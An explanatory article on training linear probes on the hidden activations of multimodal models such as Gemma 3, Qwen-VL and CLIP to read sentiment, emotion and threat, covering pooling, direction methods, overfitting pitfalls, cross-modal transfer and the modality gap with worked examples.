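# Probing the hidden activations of multimodal models for concepts such as sentiment and threat

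## Multimodal models, hidden activations and probes

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. It turns each input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes on those. Researchers call the vectors at the intermediate stages hidden activations. They can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them alone whether the input was pleasant or unpleasant, or whether it was dangerous.

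A probe trained on one modality can also be tested on another. If a probe trained to detect danger from sentences also picks out dangerous photographs, the model may represent danger in a form that words and pictures share. Decoding a concept from activations does not show that the concept has the same representation across modalities or tasks, and neither finding shows that the representation affects what the model does, so each claim needs its own evidence.

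### From a dog to a list of numbers

Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, has a version with about 4 billion parameters that can take a photograph of a snarling dog and the sentence "a dog is about to attack" as input together. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Short common words usually get one token each, so this sentence becomes about six tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table that it learned during training.

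The photograph takes more processing, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The model divides the 896 × 896 pixel input into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. A vision encoder called SigLIP, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, computes a vector for each patch. The model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches, which reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) converts each vector to the width that the language model uses. Each image vector then takes up a position in the sequence, as a word does, and is called a visual token, though no word in the vocabulary corresponds to it.

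The language model then processes the sequence in layers. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this version of Gemma 3 has 34 of them and works with vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions (this is attention) and transforms each position on its own. It does not overwrite the vector it finds. It computes an update and adds it:

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + update(ℓ, t)

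where ℓ is the layer and t the token position. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and a hidden activation, in most of the work on probing language models, is the content of that stream at one layer and one position. The dog photograph alone produces 256 × 34 = 8,704 such vectors, and the sentence about 200. A probe usually needs one vector per input, so researchers pick a layer and then either average over positions or take a single one.

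### Where the modalities meet

The model's architecture determines whether the photograph's vectors can be compared with the sentence's. What matters most is where the two inputs are first mapped into a shared vector space.

In CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, they meet only at the very end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each encoder produces a feature vector, f_image or f_text. Two learned matrices map these into a common embedding space, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the results:

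similarity = cos(W_image f_image, W_text f_text)

Training pushes this number up for real pairs and down for mismatched ones. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each photograph has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Only the final embeddings are directly comparable. The two encoders have different weights, and even where two layers have the same width, the fortieth number in one does not correspond to the fortieth number in the other. A probe trained on a middle layer of the text encoder therefore gives meaningless results on a middle layer of the image encoder.

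Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series use a second design, in which developers attach a vision encoder to a language model. After projection, image vectors pass through the same layers as text vectors, with the same weights, so a researcher can apply one probe to both at any layer of the language model. This doesn't work inside the vision encoder, because text doesn't pass through it. The training gives some reason to expect images and text to share representations in the language model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trained only the connecting module, on about 67 billion tokens, while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. The module therefore had to produce image vectors that a language model trained on text could already use. In the next stage, the developers trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens. Google DeepMind's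 *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder that stays frozen throughout.

Early layers need some care because the language model may still be receiving image features there. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack, so at layer 1 some image features have not yet been added. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the original DeepStack added features from extra, higher-resolution crops, while Qwen adds features on the same grid from other encoder depths. The Granite models do the same as Qwen but also re-compress the encoder's final features. Layer 2 is therefore not the same stage of processing in every model.

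Omni-modal models extend the second design to sound. In Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), an audio encoder turns a recording into roughly one vector per 40 milliseconds, so two seconds of growling become about 50 vectors. These join the text and image vectors in one language model, called the Thinker. A second component, the Talker, produces speech from the Thinker's output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which probes the 7-billion-parameter version for emotion, reports that its Thinker has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. Text, image and audio activations can be compared layer by layer in the Thinker. For video with a soundtrack, the model alternates the two streams in two-second chunks, pictures first. Later positions can draw on earlier ones, so an activation at an audio position may already contain information from the picture. Testing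 what the growl alone conveys therefore requires presenting it without the video. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with the same arrangement but coarser audio vectors, each covering 160 milliseconds.

A few recent models have no separate encoders. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels and raw 40-millisecond slices of sound directly into the language model. Even so, the modalities mostly don't mix in the early layers. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, fed this model 1,000 recordings of speech and varied the accompanying picture and text, including instructions to transcribe the speech or to name its emotion. They then measured how similar the audio activations remained, on a scale where 1 means an identical geometry.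 Similarity stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48 and then gradually fell, so the early layers act as an implicit encoder. A shared stream makes it possible to compare vectors from different modalities, but it doesn't guarantee that they have anything in common in those early layers.

### Probes, directions and scores

In its simplest form a probe is linear. It multiplies the activation h by a learned weight vector w, adds a constant b, and squashes the result into a probability:

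p(danger | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts only w and b, while the model stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016), who gave the method its name, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They also explained why it makes sense to keep the probes simple. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels. Later layers can't add information about it, but they can make it easier to extract, and a linear probe measures how easy it has become. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

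A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which examples with the concept and examples without it differ. The probe's own w is one candidate. Another comes from averages: take the mean activation over dangerous inputs and subtract the mean over harmless ones. For several concepts at once, the reference point can be their joint mean. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed for each of six emotions e

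d(e) = μ(e) − average of μ over all six emotions

where μ(e) is the mean activation for that emotion. They then removed directions along which neutral inputs vary and scaled what was left to length 1.

Papers usually report a probe's success as accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe labels correctly, and it requires a cut-off. Chance accuracy is 50% for two balanced classes and 20% for the five emotions that Wang and colleagues use. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ordering.

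The difference between accuracy and AUC matters a lot when a probe is transferred between modalities. Suppose a probe trained on sentences has a cut-off of 0, and it scores two photographs of snarling dogs at 5.1 and 4.8 and two of sleeping dogs at 3.2 and 2.9. It labels all four photographs dangerous, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Its AUC is 1, because it scores both snarling dogs above both sleeping dogs. Only the cut-off is wrong, which can easily happen because image and text activations tend to sit in separate regions of the space (the modality gap).

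Psychologists often describe feelings by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or calm they are). The snarling dog is unpleasant and intense, a funeral is unpleasant but much calmer, and a puppy running round the garden is pleasant and intense. Threat, meaning danger that the input shows or describes, is different from both. A frightened face can be low in valence and high in arousal with no danger in view, while an engineering note about a cracked dam describes a serious threat in a neutral tone. Threat is also different from a harmful request to the model, and from the model's refusal of one.

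### Where the method comes from

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain scans from one setting and testing them on scans from another before the method was applied to language models. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) review these studies in *Multivariate cross-classification*. In their example, a classifier is trained on brain activity recorded while people look at apples and bananas, then tested on activity recorded while they touch them. If it still tells the two fruits apart, the representation is invariant to modality. Kaplan's group had already trained classifiers on brain responses to the sounds of six objects and decoded the same objects from responses to silent videos, and vice versa. The review also covers a study by Peelen and colleagues, which found similar patterns of brain activity for emotions whether people saw faces and body postures or heard voices.

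Alain and Bengio applied the classifier to artificial networks a year later, though within a single modality. They also found that a probe can do well on features that training never shaped. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, probes on the random early layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined individual units in CLIP and found some that respond to one idea in several forms, including a "Spider-Man" neuron and a group of emotion neurons. As *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) points out, these neurons sit in CLIP's image encoder, so the text they respond to is text in a picture, received as pixels. This is a weaker result than finding a unit that responds to both a photograph and a typed sentence. The 2023 paper came closer to that, with units inside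 a text-trained transformer that respond to particular image content once a vision encoder is connected.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that features learned from text activations in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to images of the same things. They had found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues ran a similar test on a small open model in *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, which they presented as work in progress. They checked which text-trained features fired on photographs. For dolphins, the most common feature at the input layer related to cooking recipes and server deployment, but by layer 10 a feature for underwater animals and marine research fired on 88 of 100 pictures. At layer 12, a feature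 for cloud computing fired on 89 of 100 photographs of clouds. Something clearly carries over from text to images in that case, but it seems at least partly tied to the word rather than the thing.

### What a transfer score can support

Suppose a probe trained to separate threatening sentences from harmless ones also ranks photographs well by threat at the same layer. Dangerous sentences and dangerous photographs then both tend to lie further along the probe's direction than their harmless counterparts. We can infer that the two modalities share some structure that a probe can read.

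Xing and colleagues compared text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion within the same model and found cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the overlap is probably real, but most of each vector is not shared. Even if a threat probe scores well, the shared part could represent something other than threat, such as unpleasantness or the presence of teeth.

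A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. In one experiment that Kaplan and colleagues discuss, activity in a brain region distinguished rock, paper and scissors gestures both when people made them and when they watched them, yet a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. The region may hold two separate but intermingled codes. Transfer can also depend on direction. In another study, a classifier trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but one trained on performed actions failed on imagined ones.

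When a probe succeeds on the test set, it shows tolerance to whatever differs between the training and test sets. *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* gives this general rule for brain recordings, and it also applies to probes of multimodal models. In the dog example, at least three things could differ between the two sets.

- The modality: the danger arrives as a sentence or as a photograph. A concept is modality-invariant if the same direction reads it either way.
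- The task: the prompt tells the model to describe the scene, or to count the dogs. Task-invariance means that the direction still works whatever the instruction.
- The stimulus source: the photographs come from a news archive or an image generator, the sentences from novels or a chatbot. Invariance to source means that the direction does not depend on the collection.

A text-to-image test addresses modality-invariance directly, provided that the training and test sets are separate. Kaplan and colleagues criticise one study on this point because it trained its classifier on three of four formats (sounds, speech, print and photographs) and tested it on the fourth.

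A test that keeps the prompt fixed provides no evidence about task-invariance. Changing the prompt may not provide much either, depending on the model's design. If the image comes before the instruction and each position draws only on earlier ones, the image activations cannot change with the instruction. In the model that *PaliGemma* (2024) describes, by contrast, image tokens can attend to the prompt and adjust to the task.

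The effect of source is hard to separate from that of modality, because sentences and photographs seldom come from the same place. Xing and colleagues therefore used several sources for each modality: stories from three language models, two collections of real faces, and two sets of synthetic images. The two face collections gave different results. In vectors from RAF-DB, disgust lay closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas in vectors from AffectNet, disgust was more often grouped with anger and fear with surprise. Both collections contain photographs of faces with the same six labels, so modality cannot explain the difference.

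## How a concept probe is built

Researchers developed most of the procedure on written text, usually testing it on sentiment in film reviews. In 2023 Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda reported that language models represent sentiment along a direction in activation space. They supported this with probes and activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the processing of another. Researchers have since mostly studied where and how to read that direction. The results depend on choices that researchers start making well before they fit a classifier.

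### Texts, labels and prompt

A probe needs labelled examples. SST-2 is a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 6,920 of these sentences and tested them on 1,821 others. Positive reviews tend to contain words like "charming", so a probe can do well on SST-2 by detecting vocabulary alone.

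Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested how much emotion probes depend on emotion words. One set of 80 texts named or signalled eight emotions with words such as "devastated". A second set of 96 vignettes contained no emotion words; one describes a table set for two, an untouched plate, and an urn beside a man's photograph. The AUC for telling the eight emotions apart fell only from 1.000 on the first set to 0.981 on the second in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.999 to 0.933 in the 1-billion-parameter version. (Chance on this measure is 0.5, although the paper gives it as 12.5%.) But a probe trained on the smaller model's activations for the first set reached only 0.809 on the vignettes, so it had relied partly on the emotion words.

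Labels can also be ambiguous, which no choice of layer will fix. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. The dataset labels "A tornado came through my area last week" as "terrified" rather than "afraid", and it's hard to see why. The probes separated lonely from furious with 98.8% accuracy, but afraid from terrified with only 60.3% (chance is 50%).

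The researcher then puts every text in the same prompt. If only the positive reviews began with "Review:", a probe could separate the classes by that word. The prompt may contain only the text, or it may also ask the model a question about the text, and this choice matters a lot.

### Layers, tokens and pooling

The next step is to run the frozen model once on each text and save its residual stream. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Bollepally and colleagues used, has 29 levels (the initial embeddings plus 28 layers) and a width of 3,072. A text of 20 tokens gives 580 vectors. Mean pooling reduces them to one by averaging over the tokens at a chosen level:

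h̄(ℓ) = (1/T) × Σ h(ℓ, t), summed over the T tokens of the text

Bollepally and colleagues excluded the marker that opens every input from the average. Each position in this model draws only on earlier ones, so the marker's vector is the same for every text. Including it would add a constant divided by T, which would make the average depend partly on the text's length.

Averaging gives early tokens the same weight as later ones, even though the model processes them with less context. In "The plot drags, but the ending is lovely", it computes the vectors for the tokens before "but" without access to the second half. The last token can draw on the whole sentence, which is why many earlier studies used it as a summary, but it often performs worse. Di Palma and colleagues compared six ways of reducing many vectors to one: the mean, the maximum or the minimum of each dimension, those three joined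 end to end, a weighted mean, and the last token. With Llama 3.1 8B and six emotions in tweets, the best last-token probe reached 68.85%, while the best probe on the joined vectors reached 86.85%. On SST-2, the gap was under one point.

A probe of a multimodal model can use activations from image tokens, text tokens or both. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared these options in Qwen2.5-VL in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, though they were not probing for sentiment or threat. They gave the model about 2,100 single words, each with a picture retrieved for it, and trained linear regressions to predict how concrete people find the word and how easily it evokes a mental image. Predictions were consistently poor from averaged image tokens, better from averaged text tokens, and in between from the average of the two.

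That result leaves open whether image tokens are a good place to look for sentiment or danger. The target was a property of the word, and in a sample of 500 words, annotators judged the picture a clear match for only 20.9% of the hard-to-visualise ones. When the danger is in the picture, as in a photograph of a snarling dog, image tokens are the obvious place to start. Averaging them may dilute the signal, though, because a dog that covers 20 of 256 positions contributes less than a tenth of the vectors. Text tokens that follow a picture reflect both inputs, and Jiang and colleagues found that their text-token probes got worse when a real photograph replaced a blank one.

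### Why the last token may hold an answer

The model computes its next word from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, so the stream there must end up holding whatever determines that word. If the prompt asks which emotion a text expresses, the next word is probably the name of an emotion. A probe at that position may therefore read a percept (information the model has extracted from the input), the answer it is about to give, or a mixture of the two.

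In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) varied the prompt but always probed the last token. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only a tweet, accuracy on six emotions peaked at 57% between layers 3 and 7, then gradually fell to 51–54% in the upper half of the network. When the prompt opened with a question about the emotion, accuracy kept rising and reached 81% around layer 26. They argue that the question makes the emotion useful for predicting the next word, so the model keeps that information through the final layers, whereas without the question later layers can replace it with something more useful.

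They also use this to explain a disagreement in the literature. Di Palma and colleagues used bare texts and found emotion most readable in early layers, while Tak and colleagues found it most readable in the middle layers, using a prompt that asked for the emotion and included worked examples. The explanation is plausible but can't be complete. In one of the paper's own controls, a longer prompt that also asked for the primary emotion peaked at only 58% on the tweets, hardly better than with no question. Asking for the emotion is evidently not enough, and the prompt's wording has an effect that nobody has explained.

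Keeman's probes read activations at the colon after the word "Answer", where the model is especially likely to be forming its answer. At that position, the tokens that received the most attention included the labels "joy" and "sadness" from the prompt's two worked examples. This happened for texts with emotion words and for texts without them.

To find out what a text or image itself conveys, it is safer to place it before any question and pool activations over only the tokens of that text or image. In a model that processes tokens strictly from left to right, a later question can't affect those activations.

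### Three ways to compute a direction

Most researchers centre and rescale the vectors before fitting. In the data of Bollepally and colleagues, the raw average vectors for different emotions had cosines above 0.99 with one another, because all the texts share a large common component. Subtracting the overall mean exposes the differences. The mean and the scale should come from the training examples only. (With two modalities, whose mean to subtract becomes a problem of its own.)

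Logistic regression then looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

L(w, b) = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

where p = σ(w · h + b), y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The method assumes that the log-odds of a positive label change linearly with the activation. It makes no assumption about the shape of the two clouds of points.

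The difference of class means requires no fitting:

d = μ(positive) − μ(negative)

Projecting each review's activations onto d gives the review's score. This is the best linear rule if the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, but real activations rarely are.

A third method uses averages over several categories, such as joy, fear and sadness, and doesn't need anyone to mark them as positive or negative. With μ(k) the average for category k and m the average of those averages, the first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

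Σ [ v · (μ(k) − m) ]², summed over the categories

This method assumes that the categories differ mostly in the concept of interest. For a balanced set of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, that may well be valence. If all the emotions are unpleasant, v is more likely to track arousal, or even subject matter. The sign of v is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which end is pleasant. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derives a valence axis from nine such averages. Maheswaran and Desarkar used a related method. They paired texts that express different emotions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and took the first principal component of up to 200 differences.

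The methods can find very different directions, even in a small example. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and positive sentiment raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Within each class, both numbers also vary with something irrelevant, such as the length of the review. This noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in each number and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The difference of means is (1, 0), and scoring reviews along it gives an AUC of 0.76. With enough data, logistic regression approaches the inverse of the noise covariance times the difference of means, which is proportional to (1, −0.9) and gives an AUC of 0.95. It puts a large weight on the second number, which sentiment doesn't affect, because subtracting that number cancels noise in the first. The two directions are 42° apart. The principal component of the class averages would match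 the difference of means here, because there are only two classes.

A logistic probe's weights define a direction that separates the classes, whereas the difference of means is the average change in activations between them. The two are easy to confuse when a paper calls its vector only "the sentiment direction". The choice also affects accuracy. At layer 11, the logistic probe of Bollepally and colleagues classified 63.6% of held-out texts correctly. Assigning each text to the nearest class average was correct for 52.1%, below the 54.6% achieved by a classifier that used weighted word counts and no language model.

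### The capacity problem

Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels on thousands of examples if the activations have thousands of dimensions. An affine classifier (weights plus a constant) in d dimensions can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. In two dimensions, three points are in general position if they don't lie on one line, and a straight line can then split them in any way. This isn't possible for the four corners of a square, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

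The argument for any d is short. Give each example a target y(i) of +1 or −1 and require

w · h(i) + b = y(i) for i = 1, …, n

This is a system of n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations are independent, so a solution exists for any targets.

Gemma-2-9B, one of the models that Keeman probed, has a width of 3,584, the same as the Thinker in Qwen2.5-Omni. A probe at that width can fit any labelling of 3,585 examples, so it could perfectly separate Keeman's whole set of 96 vignettes and 96 neutral texts even if the labels were random. Larger datasets can have the same problem. When Di Palma and colleagues joined three pooled vectors from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they represented each review with 12,288 numbers but had only 6,920 training reviews.

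A probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the model represents sentiment. On held-out texts, a probe that has only memorised such labels performs at chance. After Bollepally and colleagues shuffled their training labels, held-out accuracy was 10.6%, where chance is 10%. This test works only if the texts are new. Maheswaran and Desarkar built the test pairs for their principal-component directions by re-pairing training texts, so high scores within one dataset are weak evidence of generalisation. Their scores across datasets are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions from scenarios written by a language model correctly ordered 75.5% to 86% of tweet pairs, depending on the emotion. A random split can also place near-copies of a text in both the training and test sets. Splitting by group prevents this by keeping related texts in the same set.

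When the training data are separable, infinitely many boundaries separate them, and plain logistic regression has no finite solution. Doubling w and b makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without end. Regularisation stops this growth by adding a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the loss. The penalty favours small weights, which usually work better on new data. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead sets many of them to exactly zero. Bollepally and colleagues tried that too, and their probe still scored 60.9% with 63.4% of its weights at zero. The sparse probe kept between 858 and 1,318 dimensions per emotion, and they conclude that the emotion information is spread over many dimensions.

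Choosing the layer with the best test score can also inflate a probe's reported accuracy. If a model's 28 layers contained nothing about sentiment, probes tested on 100 reviews would each score 50% on average, give or take 5 points, but the best of 28 independent probes would score about 60%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report the score on another. Bollepally and colleagues held out 20% of their texts, chose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation on the rest, and then tested once. Accuracy fell from 65.6% in cross-validation to 63.6% on the held-out texts. With 800 test texts, the sampling error is about 1.7 points, so the drop could be due to selection bias or chance.

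Di Palma and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no validation set. For the largest model, they had up to 2,304 combinations of 32 layers, six pooling methods and twelve classifiers, and their headline figures are the best results. Luck probably raised these figures, perhaps by up to a percentage point of accuracy. This hardly affects the finding that sentiment can be read from activations, but it makes small differences between layers meaningless. For example, their top two results on SST-2, at layers 3 and 14, differ by about one test sentence.

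### Where sentiment and emotion are most readable in Llama models

| Study | Model and labels | What the probe reads | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, positive or negative reviews | Mean, maximum and minimum over tokens | 3 (14 is level) | 96.05% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Same | Last token | 14 | 95.33% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, six emotions in tweets | Mean, maximum and minimum over tokens | 0 | 86.85% |
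| Di Palma and colleagues | Same | Last token | 4 | 68.85% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B, six emotions in tweets | Last token, no question | 3 to 7 | 57% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Same | Last token, after a question | 25 to 27 | 81% |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, ten emotions in described situations | Mean over tokens | 11 | 63.6% |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is most readable in middle layers and emotion in early ones. Judging by the table, this seems to depend heavily on which tokens the probe uses. For the last token, sentiment peaks in the middle layers. With pooling, layer 3 is just as good, presumably because words like "charming" indicate the sentiment wherever they occur, while that information reaches the last token only through several layers of attention.

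The early peak for emotion in tweets looks like a vocabulary effect too. Layer 0 in that study is the output of the first transformer block, where the model has barely begun to combine words. The dataset's makers also labeled the tweets automatically from their hashtags. The described situations show more clearly what the later layers contribute. There, a probe on the averaged embeddings scored 54.5%, almost exactly the word-count baseline, and accuracy rose to 63.6% by layer 11. Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, then declined. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), which classified texts into seven categories, found the peak for Llama 3.2-3B at layer 14, halfway through, and for Qwen3-4B at layer 27, three quarters of the way. Its probes were at chance on the embeddings, which is expected if they read a single token's embedding instead of an average.

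The two last-token results for bare tweets, 68.85% and 57%, are harder to reconcile. Maheswaran and Desarkar reused the data split and empty prompt from Di Palma and colleagues, and both teams used the 8-billion-parameter instruct model. But Di Palma and colleagues tuned a linear support vector machine, while Maheswaran and Desarkar used logistic regression with a fixed penalty. If this difference in classifiers explains the gap of nearly 12 points, comparisons between papers need more caution than they usually get.

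A probe can also detect information that doesn't show up in the model's answers. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 1-billion-parameter Llama to classify SST-2 reviews without giving it examples, it got 72.1% right. Their best probe on the same model got 94.5%. The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled reviews, but the model's activations clearly contained the information needed to classify them.

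The middle layers are a sensible place to start for most models. *Nine Emotion Centroids* describes a search over six depths on a separate development set of SST-2. Standard models did best between about 50% and 67% of the way through, with AUC differences of at most 0.02 within that band. Models distilled from a reasoning model peaked at 86% depth or later, and their AUC was more than 0.20 lower in the middle. An isolated early peak is somewhat suspect. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a few of the factors behind an emotion were occasionally easiest to read in very early layers, but probes from those layers did poorly on later ones.

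## How a probe is carried from one modality to another

When researchers test a probe on another modality, they keep its weights and cut-off fixed and read activations from the same layer. The results for every combination of modalities form a transfer matrix, with the training modality in rows and the test modality in columns:

A(i, j) = score of the probe trained on modality i and tested on modality j

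With text, images and audio, the matrix has nine entries. The three on the diagonal are within-modality scores, measured on held-out examples of the training modality. The other six are transfer scores.

A transfer score is hard to interpret without the scores of probes tested on the modality they were trained on. Suppose a threat probe trained on sentences classifies 70% of photographs correctly. If it classifies only 72% of new sentences correctly, it was weak to begin with and lost little in the transfer. If a probe trained on photographs classifies 95% of new photographs correctly, the activations for photographs contain much more readable information about threat than the sentence probe picks up.

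### Why a probe can fail on another modality

Four problems can lower a transfer score, and they don't all affect accuracy and AUC in the same way.

The mean activation may shift between text and images. If every image activation differs from its text counterpart by the same vector m, every image's probe score changes by the same amount, w · m. The AUC stays the same, but all the images may end up on one side of the cut-off, as the snarling and sleeping dogs did.

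The scale of the activations may change between text and images. Suppose a probe gives threatening sentences a score of 3 and harmless ones a score of 1, with a cut-off of 2. If image activations are half as long, the scores become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe labels every photograph harmless. The AUC is again unaffected. It can fall if the scale changes more in some directions than in others, because a direction that barely varied in text may add a lot of noise to the image scores.

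The concept may lie along a different direction. The AUC then falls towards 0.5, and no choice of cut-off can repair it. (An AUC far below 0.5 would mean that the direction is reversed, which is also informative.)

Finally, the probe may rely on cues that only one modality has. A probe trained on sentences can do well by detecting words like "knife" and "attack", which most photographs don't contain. A probe trained on photographs might detect dim lighting. Relying on such cues lowers the AUC on the other modality, but so would a difference in the concept's direction between the two modalities, and the AUC alone isn't enough to tell which is the cause. Changing the training data can help. For example, the threatening sentences could leave out words like "knife", as Keeman's vignettes left out emotion words.

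### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and half of the inputs in each modality are threatening. Activations for threatening sentences average (1, 0), and those for harmless sentences average (−1, 0). Activations for threatening photographs average (4, 3), and those for harmless photographs average (2, −3). Within each of these four groups, the two numbers vary independently around their averages, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1.

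The best text probe uses only the first number, with a cut-off of 0. It classifies Φ(1) = 84% of sentences correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. On photographs, the first number averages 4 for the threatening class and 2 for the harmless class, so the probe labels nearly everything threatening. It correctly classifies almost all the threatening photographs but only Φ(−2) = 2% of the harmless ones, or 51% overall. Its AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, the same as on sentences, because the class averages of the first number differ by 2 in both modalities.

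The average activation across all the photographs is (3, 0), and computing it requires no labels. Subtracting it from each photograph's activation moves the class averages to (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the text probe then classifies 84% of the photographs correctly.

The best image probe has weights proportional to (1, 3) and classifies 99.9% of photographs correctly. It classifies only 58% of sentences correctly, or 62% after each modality's mean is subtracted.

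| | Tested on text | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text | 84% | 51% (84% after centring) |
| Trained on images | 58% (62% after centring) | 99.9% |

A paper that reported only the 51% would make the text probe look like a failure, despite its AUC of 0.92.

Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. With centred data and noise like this, a probe's accuracy on the test modality is

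accuracy = Φ(s × cos θ)

where s is half the distance between the test modality's class averages, in standard deviations of the noise, and θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining those averages. The angle is the same both ways, with a cosine of 0.32. But s is 3.16 for photographs and 1 for sentences, so the text probe gets Φ(1) = 84% on photographs and the image probe gets Φ(0.32) = 62% on sentences. Transfer tends to look better towards the modality where the concept is easier to read. This may be why Wang and colleagues, whose emotion probes transferred in all six directions between text, images and audio, found the best transfer towards text.

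The image difference, (2, 6), contains the whole text difference, (2, 0), but their cosine is only 0.32 because the image difference also has a larger component that only images have. The low cosines that Xing and colleagues found for emotions are therefore compatible with a shared component that a probe can use, but they don't prove that one exists.

### The modality gap in CLIP

Multimodal models are well known to have different mean embeddings for different modalities. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described this shift in CLIP and similar models and called it the modality gap. In CLIP, which scales every final embedding to length 1, the average image embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, even though training had pulled matching pairs together.

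One explanation for the gap between image and text embeddings starts with the encoders before training. A deep network tends to map different inputs to similar directions, so its outputs occupy a narrow cone. Among 5,000 embeddings, the average cosine similarity between two was 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 in its text encoder. In an untrained ResNet, it was 0.99. The effect persisted when the inputs were random noise, and it largely disappeared in simple networks without non-linear steps. Each random initialisation gives a different cone, so the outputs of two separate encoders occupy different regions before training. The gap appears even if both encoders process the same data in the same modality.

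Training doesn't remove the gap between image and caption embeddings. Adding the same vector to every caption embedding changes a photograph's similarity to every caption by the same amount (ignoring the rescaling to length 1), so it gives the right caption no advantage. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and caption embeddings towards each other, recomputed the loss, and concluded that contrastive training keeps the two groups a certain distance apart. That distance depends on the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

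A year later, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, explained why classifiers can cross the gap anyway. Let x be an image embedding, y the embedding of its caption, and g = x − y the gap between them. They assume that g is the same for every pair and perpendicular to the directions along which the embeddings vary. Each image embedding is then a varying part v plus a fixed multiple of the gap, τg. They also assume that v averages zero and use targets t that average zero. A linear probe trained on images with squared error and a penalty on large weights has the loss

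τ²(w · g)² + average of (w · v − t)² + λ‖w‖²

Any weight along g increases the first and last terms and can't reduce the middle one, because v has no component along g. The best probe therefore has w · g = 0. It follows that

w · x = w · y + w · g = w · y

so the image and its caption get the same score, however wide the gap is.

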